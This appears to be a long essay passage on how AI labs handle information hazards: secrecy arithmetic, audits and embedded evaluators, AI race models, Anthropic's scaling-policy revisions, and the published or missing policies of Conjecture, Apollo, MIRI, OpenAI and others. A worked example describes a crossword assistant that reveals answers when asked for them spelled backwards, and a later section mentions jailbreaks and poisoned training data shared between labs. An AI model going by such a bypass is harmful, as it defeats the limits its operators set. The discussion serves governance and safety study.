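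The earlier formula for keeping a secret, pⁿ, gives the number of people the other lab may tell while still meeting this threshold. If each person there is 99 percent reliable, the lab may tell ten, since 0.99¹⁰ is 90.4 percent and an eleventh person would lower the figure to 89.5 percent. If each person is 95 percent reliable, the lab may tell only two. Under rules like Conjecture's, one of those two would be the coordinator, which leaves a single researcher to use the finding.

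A lab that shares information with a recipient it knows nothing about has to guess how many people will see it and how reliable they are. A published policy with access lists helps the lab estimate the number of people and, to a much lesser extent, their reliability, but only if the recipient follows the policy.

Suppose the sender is 80 percent sure that the other lab follows its policy. If it does, only five people will hear the secret, each 99 percent reliable, so the chance that they all keep it is 95.1 percent. If it doesn't, the sender puts the chance at 50 percent. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 95.1 percent plus 0.2 × 50 percent, or 86 percent, which is too low for the sender to share the secret. If an outside check made the sender 90 percent sure, the overall chance would rise to 90.6 percent and the sender should share it. The recipient behaves the same way in both cases, so credible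 evidence about a policy can be valuable even when it doesn't improve anyone's conduct.

The calculation so far ignores competition. Suppose the recipient also uses the finding to win customers, and the sender loses 0.5 as a result, whether or not the secret leaks. The threshold rises to (9 + 0.5)/(9 + 1), or 95 percent. The recipient could then tell five people who are each 99 percent reliable, or one who is 95 percent reliable. If the loss to competition were as large as B, the sender would break even only if secrecy were perfect. Conjecture's policy doesn't solve this problem, because its rules control who may know a secret but barely cover how those people may use it.

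### Checking that a lab keeps its secrets

Outsiders can't see whether a lab is keeping a secret. If no leak is known, the lab may have been careful or lucky, or a leak may have gone unnoticed. If a rival starts using a similar method, it may have learned of the method from a former employee or found it independently. Conjecture's advice to discuss secrets aloud rather than in writing also makes checking harder, because following it leaves few records.

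A lab's clean record is weaker evidence that it is careful when outsiders can't trace every leak to its source. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be careful, with a 5 percent chance of a leak each year, or careless, with a 40 percent chance. If outsiders could trace every leak, five years with no leak traced to the lab would make them 91 percent confident that it was careful. If they could trace only a quarter of leaks, the same record would make them only 61 percent confident.

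In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) addressed the general problem of trust by asking developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that outsiders can test against evidence. An auditor could test the claim "Every secret project has an access document, and its leader checked it in the past three months," but could do little with "We take infohazards seriously." They recommended third-party audits, among other measures, because outsiders can't rely on developers to check themselves and developers don't want to open their files to everyone.

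An audit of an infohazard policy could be fairly unintrusive. The auditor could compare the list of people who can open a project's folder with the names in its access document, without reading the folder's contents. She could also interview a sample of staff about what they would do after an accidental disclosure, and check whether the lab had followed its own procedure after past ones. These checks would not detect leaks in private conversation. A lab could also prepare for a scheduled visit, so unannounced checks would be more informative.

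An agreed adjudicator is useful once two labs are in dispute. Conjecture's policy requires a person whom both labs trust to rule on publishing joint work, and that person could also hear complaints about leaks. Each lab could also give the adjudicator a dated, sealed description of its own work before they exchange secrets. If the recipient of a secret later claimed to have already known the method, the adjudicator could open the recipient's description to check. But an adjudicator hears only about suspected breaches, so it can do little about leaks that nobody notices.

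**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company and see its unreleased systems as it develops them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed them in September 2026 as part of a plan to slow the development of the most capable models. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who are there all the time can see much more than a visiting auditor, and a company would find it hard to stage its behaviour for months.

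The proposal mainly concerns tracking how powerful a company's internal models are, rather than whether the company keeps a rival's secrets. Evaluators could track both, but only if their terms of access covered how the company handles outside information. Their independence would also need protection, for instance from the kind of veto that Anthropic held over METR's review.

All three remedies give more people access to the secrets, and embedded evaluators learn the most. If one organisation placed staff in several competing companies, a careless evaluator could do more damage than an employee of any one company. The organisation would need its own infohazard policy, with a separate team for each company.

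An adjudicator and a yearly audit are probably enough for two labs that occasionally tell each other about a safeguard flaw. Embedded evaluators make more sense when each company's restraint depends on knowing what the others are building.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, better information about rivals can increase the danger, which is nearly the opposite of what the discussion so far has suggested.

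Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That team's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When capability mostly decides the race, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

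Armstrong and colleagues worked out how careful the teams would be under three assumptions about what they know. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
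| Lower enmity, capability matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Full knowledge is dangerous because a leader who can see a close rival has to reduce safety to stay ahead. In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 percent, while a leader with a lead of at least 1 chooses complete safety. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react to a close rival because they can't tell whether they have one.

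Complete ignorance is the safest case in both rows, but it isn't a realistic goal for companies that constantly test their own models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the actual situation, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies face a choice between the other two columns, and which is safer depends on the setting. Sharing information makes the race safer when enmity is lower and capability carries little weight.

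The number of teams can matter more than how much they know. In the first row, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 60 percent under ignorance and from 42 to 67 percent under full knowledge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous.

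The model leaves out most of what a trust-building policy is meant to do, because its teams choose their safety levels once, can't respond to what a rival does later, and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this and suggested that trust, shared discoveries and joint projects could reduce enmity. In their model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk. They also noted that secrecy can hinder trust when teams need to reach an agreement.

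Later researchers changed some of these assumptions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, whether revealing capabilities helps depends partly on what rivals learn. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close have more reason to cut corners.

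The related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a leading lab a reason to be careful about which findings it shares. In that model, a less capable or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that shared a faster training method might help the laggard catch up, even if nobody leaked anything. Sharing can also encourage restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

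Models in which firms can watch and respond to each other over time contrast most sharply with Armstrong and colleagues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can go slowly on the understanding that it will speed up if the other does.

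Hidden progress makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety research advances at 60 percent of the firms' top speed, and a firm's internal progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly moves from that pace to top speed can build a lead worth 2.4 months of full-speed work (40 percent of six months) before its rival sees anything. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep to the slow pace only if their progress becomes visible soon enough. When the risk is low, they race however open they are, and when the risk is high enough, they can hold back despite long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

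More transparency doesn't always help, even in this kind of model. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers firms that can stop permanently but may suspect that a rival never will. The firms race until disaster when trust is low, while rational firms almost always stop when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Early stopping becomes possible again only once monitoring is fast.

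These models suggest that information about a rival's progress helps when it lets firms respond to each other, and hurts when a leader learns only that someone is close behind. None of the models includes leaks of dangerous findings, and real companies know far less about the risk of disaster than the modeled firms do. The models can show how an arrangement could backfire, but not how likely that is.

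An infohazard policy can describe how a lab handles secrets without revealing how advanced its models are, so the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* applies much less to publishing a policy than to the exchanges of information that might follow. Sharing a test result, for example, may reveal how capable the tested model is. Evaluators could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company had exceeded an agreed limit. Rivals would then know when to respond without learning exactly how close the race was.

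### Anthropic and the frontier

A policy can build trust only if other people expect it to last. Two disputes about Anthropic, neither over an infohazard policy, show how that expectation can fail.

The first was about whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning the capabilities of the best available models. Anthropic has long argued that some safety research requires large models. In 2023 it wrote that it must make every effort to keep such research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies.

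Some people who talked to Amodei came away expecting more than that. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern, the pseudonymous essayist, recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 left him with the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier.

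As evidence of restraint, Anthropic's defenders can point to its decision to use the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it, although a release before ChatGPT could have brought the company a lot of money and attention. Several employees reportedly said later that not advancing the frontier had been a strategic priority at the time and never an explicit commitment. A company can describe its current strategy without promising to keep it when circumstances change.

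Critics reply that investors and employees made important decisions based on these assurances. They think Anthropic should have said so if the plan changed, and if people misunderstood the plan, the company should have corrected them before taking their money or labour.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because it depends on private conversations. Amodei may have made a promise, described an intention, or expressed himself unclearly. A dated public statement would have protected whichever side was right, which supports Conjecture's first reason for publishing. The dispute also suggests a limit to Conjecture's advice to avoid putting things in writing. Two labs may have good reason to discuss a secret only in person, but they should still write down what each has agreed to do with it.

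### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

The second dispute is about a commitment that Anthropic did write down. The company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

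In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to pause, so this reassures a rival much less than a duty to pause would.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company stops while a less careful competitor continues, the world may be no safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes an example in which a leader slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing. The leader's payoff falls slightly, from 0.345 to 0.340, because it gives up its lead for only a temporary period of safety. (The example measures the firm's expected profits, not the public's safety.)

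Anthropic also keeps the earlier versions of its policy online and lists what changed. In October 2024, it disclosed several failures to follow the first version, including finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of others. These failures were small, but reporting them gives outsiders some evidence of how the company treats its own rules. Version 3.2 requires regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets the Trust approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

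Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025. He described the process as long and laborious and denied that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked. He wanted people to judge changes on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

Critics answered that people had relied on the old version when deciding where to work and whom to support. The promise to pause also mattered most when competitors were close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If the company can withdraw the promise because competitors are close, others can't plan around it.

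Both sides could be right, since the new policy may be better for the world than the old one and the revision may still have made Anthropic's next promise less valuable. A commenter on the dispute suggested an easy improvement, which was for Anthropic to commit publicly to a revision procedure that was no slower than the one it already followed in practice but that it couldn't bypass.

Such a procedure would matter even more for an infohazard policy. An employee who dislikes a new scaling policy can resign, but a lab that has shared a secret can't take it back if the recipient later relaxes its rules. Before sharing, the two labs could agree that the recipient will handle the secret under rules at least as strict as those in force when it was shared, unless the sender agrees to a change.

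## Which organisations have made public commitments

Conjecture published its infohazard policy in July 2022, hoping to encourage other organisations to publish or adopt similar ones. Four months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many people and organisations had expressed support, but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. As far as Conjecture knew, one organisation had adopted such a policy privately.

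At least two small organisations have probably borrowed from Conjecture's infohazard policy since then. None of the companies that build the most capable models is known to have made an equivalent public commitment.

Public commitments fall into four levels, depending on how much they tell outsiders:

- A full policy in public, which lets outsiders read what the organisation restricts and who decides. Conjecture has one, and so does Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.
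- A public statement that a procedure exists, without the procedure itself. Anthropic made one in 2023.
- A general statement that the organisation will withhold some research. OpenAI and MIRI both made one in 2018.
- Silence, which is the most common.

### Conjecture and Apollo Research

Conjecture's policy is still the most detailed. Conjecture published a long post explaining its reasoning and a shorter version, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which goes almost straight to the rules. Under these rules, ideally only people with a need to know would learn how many secret projects exist. Outsiders can therefore read the full policy but can't tell how many projects Conjecture has applied it to.

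Apollo Research's policy resembles Conjecture's. Apollo's director, Marius Hobbhahn, drafted it with his colleague Dan Braun. Hobbhahn had also co-written the post with Chan on whether to publish interpretability research. Apollo uses the same three disclosure levels (secret, private and public) and says it drew them from an existing scheme and from its own experience with infohazard policies. Lee Sharkey, who had worked at Conjecture, suggested changes to the draft. Conjecture's policy is very probably the source.

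The two policies differ most in which projects start as secret and who decides whether to publish. Apollo initially treats every project as secret, while Conjecture does so only for those that might advance capabilities. Conjecture has project members and outside advisers vote on publication, whereas Apollo's director normally decides after consulting whoever proposed the project and, optionally, someone from the security team. Apollo said it might later give trusted outsiders a say.

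Apollo's approach makes it easier to release harmless work, which matters when everything starts out secret. It also depends heavily on one person's judgement. Apollo partly compensates by reviewing a project's safety implications at every stage and widening the audience in small steps, so someone might catch a mistake before the work reaches everyone.

Apollo's scope is also wider. It covers insights that could speed up AI progress, findings about dangerous capabilities that bad actors could exploit, and the secrets of the companies whose models it tests. To protect those secrets, Apollo uses nondisclosure agreements and tries to hide unnecessary details from its own staff. An engineer running a test might see only "model 1", without learning which company built it. Other companies could copy this simple method when they need outside help with a secret project.

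Apollo published less than Conjecture about how it handles violations and disputes. Its policy sets no penalty for leaks and no procedure for settling disagreements over who may join a secret project. A company deciding whether to trust Apollo would have to cover these points in a contract.

Apollo Research later replaced this policy with a shorter statement, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under the new norms, projects still start at the highest level of restriction, and anyone who wants to lower the restriction must justify doing so. The statement no longer names the three levels or the person who decides. Apollo also says it removes sensitive information from its publications and is working towards formal security certification.

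Certification could give clients better evidence about Apollo Research's passwords and access controls than Apollo's own description does, but it would not show whether Apollo makes good decisions about which findings to publish. Those decisions may soon matter more, because Apollo argued in September 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

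### Anthropic's review procedure

Anthropic confirmed in 2023 that it has an infohazard review, but it has not published the rules. It confirmed the review in a public discussion of a post about its approach to AI safety. A reader took the post to mean that Anthropic generally kept capabilities research private and published the rest, and thought this distinction was too simple.

The reader's first example was RLHF, which Anthropic counted as safety research. Much of the first Claude model's usefulness came from feedback training. The reader therefore thought that by not releasing the model in 2022, Anthropic had in effect held back alignment research because of its side effects. The second example was Hyena, whose designers had drawn on interpretability research. The reader suggested that Anthropic should keep some work of both kinds private.

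Anthropic replied that it did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". For each release, it weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities. In difficult cases it used a formal infohazard review procedure. It declined to discuss in detail what it regarded as safe to publish because it thought this would be irresponsible.

Outsiders can learn from this answer that an interpretability paper from Anthropic has not had automatic clearance. They can't learn who reviews the papers, whether the reviewers can block one, or whether anyone outside the company takes part. The answer also doesn't define a difficult case. That definition could be the most important part of the procedure, because a formal review can't catch a dangerous finding that researchers never refer to it.

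Anthropic had a reasonable argument for keeping the criteria private. A detailed list of the results it considers dangerous could show competitors where to look, as news of Conjecture's interest in a technique might. But this argument applies mainly to technical details, and Anthropic could reveal how many people sit on a review, how long they have, and whether a researcher can appeal, without pointing anyone towards a faster training method. Conjecture published most of its procedure, along with five fairly general examples.

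Another weakness of the statement is that Anthropic could change or abandon the infohazard review without anyone outside noticing, whereas it publishes changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

There is no known newer or more detailed public description of the review. Anthropic has since published much more about how it removes sensitive material from its Risk Reports, including when outsiders may check the redactions. Those rules cover reports on the safety of its models, so another lab can't learn from them how Anthropic would handle a research finding, whether that lab shared it or Anthropic's own researchers made it.

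### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early public warning from an AI developer that it would publish less. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

The clause is a prediction and does not commit OpenAI to withholding anything specific. It specifies no dangerous subjects, decision-maker or procedure. OpenAI could cite it even if it stopped publishing for purely commercial reasons. The clause does separate safety research from other research, so a critic could fairly object if OpenAI withheld both equally.

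The Charter goes much further on cooperation. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would probably require the two organisations to share their most sensitive findings. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so the Charter has no rules for handling those findings.

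It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers the clause in force or regards the Charter mostly as a historical document. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles to guide the company's work, and none of them mentions publishing or withholding research. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these principles guide how it builds AI and approaches public policy.

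The new principles suggest that OpenAI's leaders have become more comfortable with openness about models, at least in hindsight. Altman recalled being nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and called this a "misplaced worry". He said the episode led OpenAI to release systems gradually so that society could adapt. But OpenAI could give people access to every model this way and never explain how it trained them. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, which gives outsiders grounds to ask what happened to the publishing clause.

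### Other general statements

When MIRI announced its policy in November 2018, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. He said OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on its own Charter clause.

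MIRI's public commitment was much stronger than OpenAI's because it set a default for most of its research and a test for exceptions. However, an outsider could not use it to predict who would hear a particular secret.

Orthogonal, a European non-profit for theoretical alignment research, planned to follow Conjecture's example. In *Orthogonal*, the organisation's announcement, Leake called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent" for internal sharing. By default, Orthogonal would share work with outside readers as unlisted posts, which people can open if they have the link but won't find by browsing. This is convenient for sharing drafts with a few colleagues, but any recipient can pass on the link, so it would be a poor way to protect a finding that could do serious harm.

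Orthogonal's announcement expressed an intention but did not include a full policy. The organisation's founder later took a stronger public position in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024), arguing that basically all AI research could be dangerous to spread because capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers and have more resources. This is an appeal to other researchers, so it doesn't establish what rules Orthogonal's own staff follow.

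EleutherAI has made the loosest of these commitments, which consists only of Leahy's account of how it decides whether to publish each piece of work. Leahy helped found both EleutherAI and Conjecture, but when Conjecture launched in 2022, he said that its rules would not affect EleutherAI, which would continue to work openly.

### Where no policy is public

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Redwood Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute have no known public infohazard policy. Google DeepMind reportedly delays publishing some papers, but delays can protect a commercial lead as well as the public. Conjecture used Redwood's staff as an example of a group that might receive private information, but this does not show that Redwood had agreed to any rules.

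Some of these organisations may have unpublished internal policies. Conjecture already knew of one private policy in 2022, so the lack of a public commitment does not prove that an organisation is careless. Another lab can ask to see an organisation's policy before sharing a finding, although it would have to ask each organisation separately.

The table compares all fourteen organisations. "Not public" means that there is no known public answer.

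| Organisation | Date | What is public | Scope | Who decides | Outside check | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | July 2022 | Full policy | Findings that could speed up progress towards AGI | Project members and the coordinator, who is the chief executive | Outside advisers must approve publication | Policy still on its website in August |
| Apollo Research | Undated; shorter statement in November 2025 | Disclosure levels, default and decision-maker | Misuse, faster AI progress and clients' secrets | Director, under the earlier policy | None required for publication | 2025 statement still on its website |
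| Anthropic | 2023 | Statement that a formal review exists | All research releases | Not public | Not public | No newer description known |
| OpenAI | 2018 | Charter clause expecting less publication | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Not public | Not public | Charter on its website in June; clause absent from the April principles |
| MIRI | November 2018 | Default of keeping results internal, with reasons | Most of its research | Not public | Not public | No public withdrawal known; the focus has moved to policy and communication |
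| Orthogonal | Undated | Intention to follow Conjecture's example | Findings that could speed up AI | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| EleutherAI | 2022 | Co-founder's statement that it weighs each publication | All publications | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Google DeepMind | None | No policy known; reported delays to some papers | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
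| Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Redwood Research, METR, UK AI Security Institute | None | No policy known | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Only two of these fourteen organisations, Conjecture and Apollo, have published something close to a full policy, so only one of the 91 possible pairs can read each other's near-full policies. Neither is among the companies most likely to discover a major new training method.

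The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* does not fill this gap because it is non-binding and covers only one kind of safety test.

A large company has little reason to copy Conjecture. It can already protect a faster training method as a trade secret, without explaining the decision to anyone. If it published an infohazard policy, people could complain when it broke the rules. A policy like Conjecture's would also commit the company to treating faster AI progress as a danger, which would be awkward for a business that sells increasingly capable models. Verbal support creates none of these problems, so the support Conjecture received in 2022 was weak evidence that anyone would follow its example.

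### What became of MIRI's closed research

In December 2019, a year after announcing its policy, MIRI reported "steady progress" on its undisclosed research, though it was disappointed by the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work.

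Soares did not know why it had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He did not mention secrecy as a cause, though it could have kept outside readers from catching mistakes.

The failure is poor evidence about whether secrecy harms research, because most ambitious research fails. Suppose a project like this has a 10 percent chance of success if researchers work openly, and an observer thinks it equally likely that secrecy cuts this to 5 percent or has no effect. Seeing the project fail should raise the observer's confidence that secrecy does this damage from 50 percent to only 51 percent. An account of the mistakes, and of when an outsider could have spotted them, would be much more informative, but MIRI described the project only in general terms.

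Outsiders have similar difficulty crediting MIRI with successes. One of its defenders pointed out that Soares had reported solving an early version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system can trust successors it builds. The defender believed him, but Soares had not published the solution, so other researchers could not check or use it.

MIRI kept its nondisclosure policy after the project failed. In 2020 most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and MIRI warned readers that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. It still published basic theory, including Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents and their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities someone has considered.

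MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it moved towards public communication, and in 2024 it said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development. It now prioritised policy, communication and governance research over technical alignment.

MIRI changed course because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. It did not present the change as a judgment on secrecy. MIRI still held back parts of its account of its communication work in 2024 because they required "discretion or timing", but this was ordinary political discretion and had little to do with fear of speeding up AI.

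In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a potential donor asked for a list of what the institute had produced and suggested that it withheld most of its work as infohazardous. A MIRI employee replied that people probably overestimated how much it had withheld for this reason. The employee said MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" out of fear of accelerating progress, but that the policy was not the reason it didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and budgets. The employee did not say whether the policy still applied.

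The employee also thought that the 2020–2021 research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. In the employee's view, the clear successes were MIRI's earlier research on the foundations of agency and its recent book. People outside MIRI could read both. The comparison is biased against closed research, because work becomes influential only if people see it, and a valuable result that stayed secret would not appear on a list like this.

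MIRI's experiment has therefore produced little of the data Clark hoped for. It has shown that a research organisation can work this way for several years and keep its funding, since Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. It is still unknown whether MIRI's secrecy prevented any harm or kept it from making a discovery.

### What became of Conjecture's policy

The November 2022 retrospective shows that Conjecture initially kept its infohazard policy, which bound all employees. Conjecture had also decided to publish research faster and with less polish to get criticism sooner, but it exempted infohazards.

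Conjecture did not report how well the rules had worked. When it published them, it promised better guidelines after some months of use, and one reader asked for a follow-up after about six months. In its retrospective, published a little before then, Conjecture was frank about its weak research results but did not disclose whether the coordinator had delayed projects, whether staff had found the secrecy hard, or whether anyone had leaked anything. No later public review is known.

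Two anonymous critics discussed Conjecture's infohazard policy in mid-2023, in a long and mostly negative assessment of the company. They considered the policy a fairly standard way to separate secret projects, similar to methods used in hedge funds and classified research. They also thought it was among the strictest at any AI company, and stricter than they would recommend.

The critics' main objection was that the policy concentrated power in Leahy, the only person with access to every project. Other employees might not know that some projects existed, so they could not judge the company's strategy or tell whether it was making AI more dangerous. The critics were unsure how serious this was because they didn't know how much Conjecture kept secret internally. Outsiders also could not judge Conjecture's new research programme, because the company was withholding the details under the policy.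 The critics suggested sharing them with a small group of trusted researchers.

They also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the company's owners could overturn it, and might do so under commercial pressure. They pointed to his changing views on releasing language models. In 2019 he planned to release his own version of GPT-2, then delayed it until a week after OpenAI had released the original. In 2021 he argued that releasing large models would help alignment research. A year later he introduced Conjecture's strict policy.

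Changing one's mind can show good judgement, especially when models are improving quickly. The critics' point about ownership is stronger than their point about Leahy's past, because even a very consistent chief executive can leave or lose control of a company.

Conjecture called the assessment "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, so its reply did not address who could overturn the policy. Conjecture complained that most of the material came from confidential discussions with potential funders, and that using it broke a mutual agreement. The critics replied that more than 90 percent of their assessment came from public information and their own impressions. The two sides disagree about whether a breach of confidence happened, and outsiders can't easily settle the question.

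Conjecture's July 2022 post was still on its website in August 2026, so the company had not publicly withdrawn the policy, though staff could have stopped following it. There is no public evidence that the policy failed, such as a known leak or a dismissal for breaking the rules. Outsiders would learn more from a short annual report on the number of secret projects, changes of disclosure level and accidental leaks. Conjecture would have to relax its own rules to publish one, because they discourage revealing how many secret projects exist.

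## Sharing dangerous findings with other labs

Two labs that want to share a dangerous finding have to agree on who will know about it, what the recipient may do with it, and who decides when they disagree. Conjecture published a few clauses for this in 2022. Six large AI developers have a broader agreement through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but the text isn't public.

### Conjecture's clauses for joint projects

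Under Conjecture's policy, the coordinators at both organisations get access to a joint secret project. A secret shared by one researcher at each lab is therefore known to four people, two of whom may never work on the project. The benefit is that someone senior at each lab knows what that lab has promised.

For a private joint project, the access document names groups instead of people. Before telling an outsider about the project, a Conjecture employee checks whether anyone in that person's group has already heard the information. The employee then discusses the general risks with the outsider, explains which groups have access, and afterwards tells colleagues that the information was shared. This system is weak where a group's membership changes. If the document names everyone at another lab, anyone that lab later hires is also allowed to hear the information, and Conjecture has no say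 in the hiring.

Tightening the rules later is also hard. If a private project becomes secret, Conjecture wants to tell everyone who already has access, where feasible, and have them read the policy. It then lists them by name. Some of those people would work for the other organisation, and Conjecture can't make them read the policy.

The policy discourages sending documents to other organisations. When staff must send one, they should share a view-only copy with specific people, so that recipients can't see earlier versions and a forwarded link won't open for anyone else.

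Only the rules for making work public provide for an adjudicator whom both organisations trust. The policy gives no procedure for settling other disagreements, such as whether to admit a new member. Inside Conjecture, the coordinator makes the final decision on new members, but a joint project has two coordinators.

### One finding, from first contact to agreed terms

Suppose a lab called Larch makes a crossword helper that is supposed to give hints and never the answer. Nadia, who works there, notices that the helper gives the answer if the user asks for it spelled backwards. A rival called Heron sells a similar helper that probably has the same flaw. This flaw can only spoil a crossword, but the labs could follow the same steps for a serious one.

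Nadia goes to Larch's coordinator, who calls his counterpart at Heron. Larch's coordinator says only that Larch has found a flaw in hint-giving assistants, that Heron's product probably has it too, and that he would like to agree on terms before describing it. Even this reveals something, because Heron's engineers could now look for the flaw themselves.

Heron's coordinator has a different problem, because she has to promise to keep a finding secret before she hears it, and her engineers may already know it. She asks for an exception covering anything Heron can prove it knew before the call, and she gives a university researcher whom both labs trust a sealed, dated list of the flaws Heron has found.

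They agree on these terms:

1. Three people at each lab, including the coordinator, may know the finding. One access document names all six.
2. Either lab may tell its other staff that a repair to the crossword helper is coming.
3. Heron may use the finding to test and repair its own helper, and for nothing else.
4. The duty of silence ends when both labs have repaired the flaw, or after 60 days.
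5. The university researcher decides whether to publish early if the labs disagree, and hears any complaint about a leak.

Nadia then explains the flaw by phone. A week later, a Heron engineer wants to bring in the contractor who maintains Heron's helper. Larch's coordinator objects because the contractor also works for a third company. The terms don't cover this, so the two coordinators have to negotiate while the flaw remains unfixed. A line in the terms giving either coordinator a veto over new members would have avoided the delay.

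Conjecture's policy includes most of the first, second and fifth terms but nothing like the third or fourth. Those two terms work for a safeguard flaw, but if Nadia had found a cheaper way to train models, no repair would end the danger, and Larch would have almost no way to check that Heron wasn't using the method.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the Forum's members had signed an agreement to share sensitive findings. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

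The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, the same three categories as the Forum's 2026 brief. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and information about a threat can include who is behind it.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak can still keep it to itself. When the agreement began, only members could receive information. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. During that year, it also tried the easier step of briefing members on lessons from each other's publications. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify the right researchers at the other companies.

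The full text of the agreement is not public. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum described legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but outsiders don't know what counts as a breach, whether there is a penalty, or what happens to the secrets a company has received if it leaves the agreement.

The brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including fixing the recipient's own weaknesses, improving safeguards, designing safety tests and planning for incidents. Most entries state that the use must be for safety or security. These limits address the fear that a rival will use a safety finding to build a better product.

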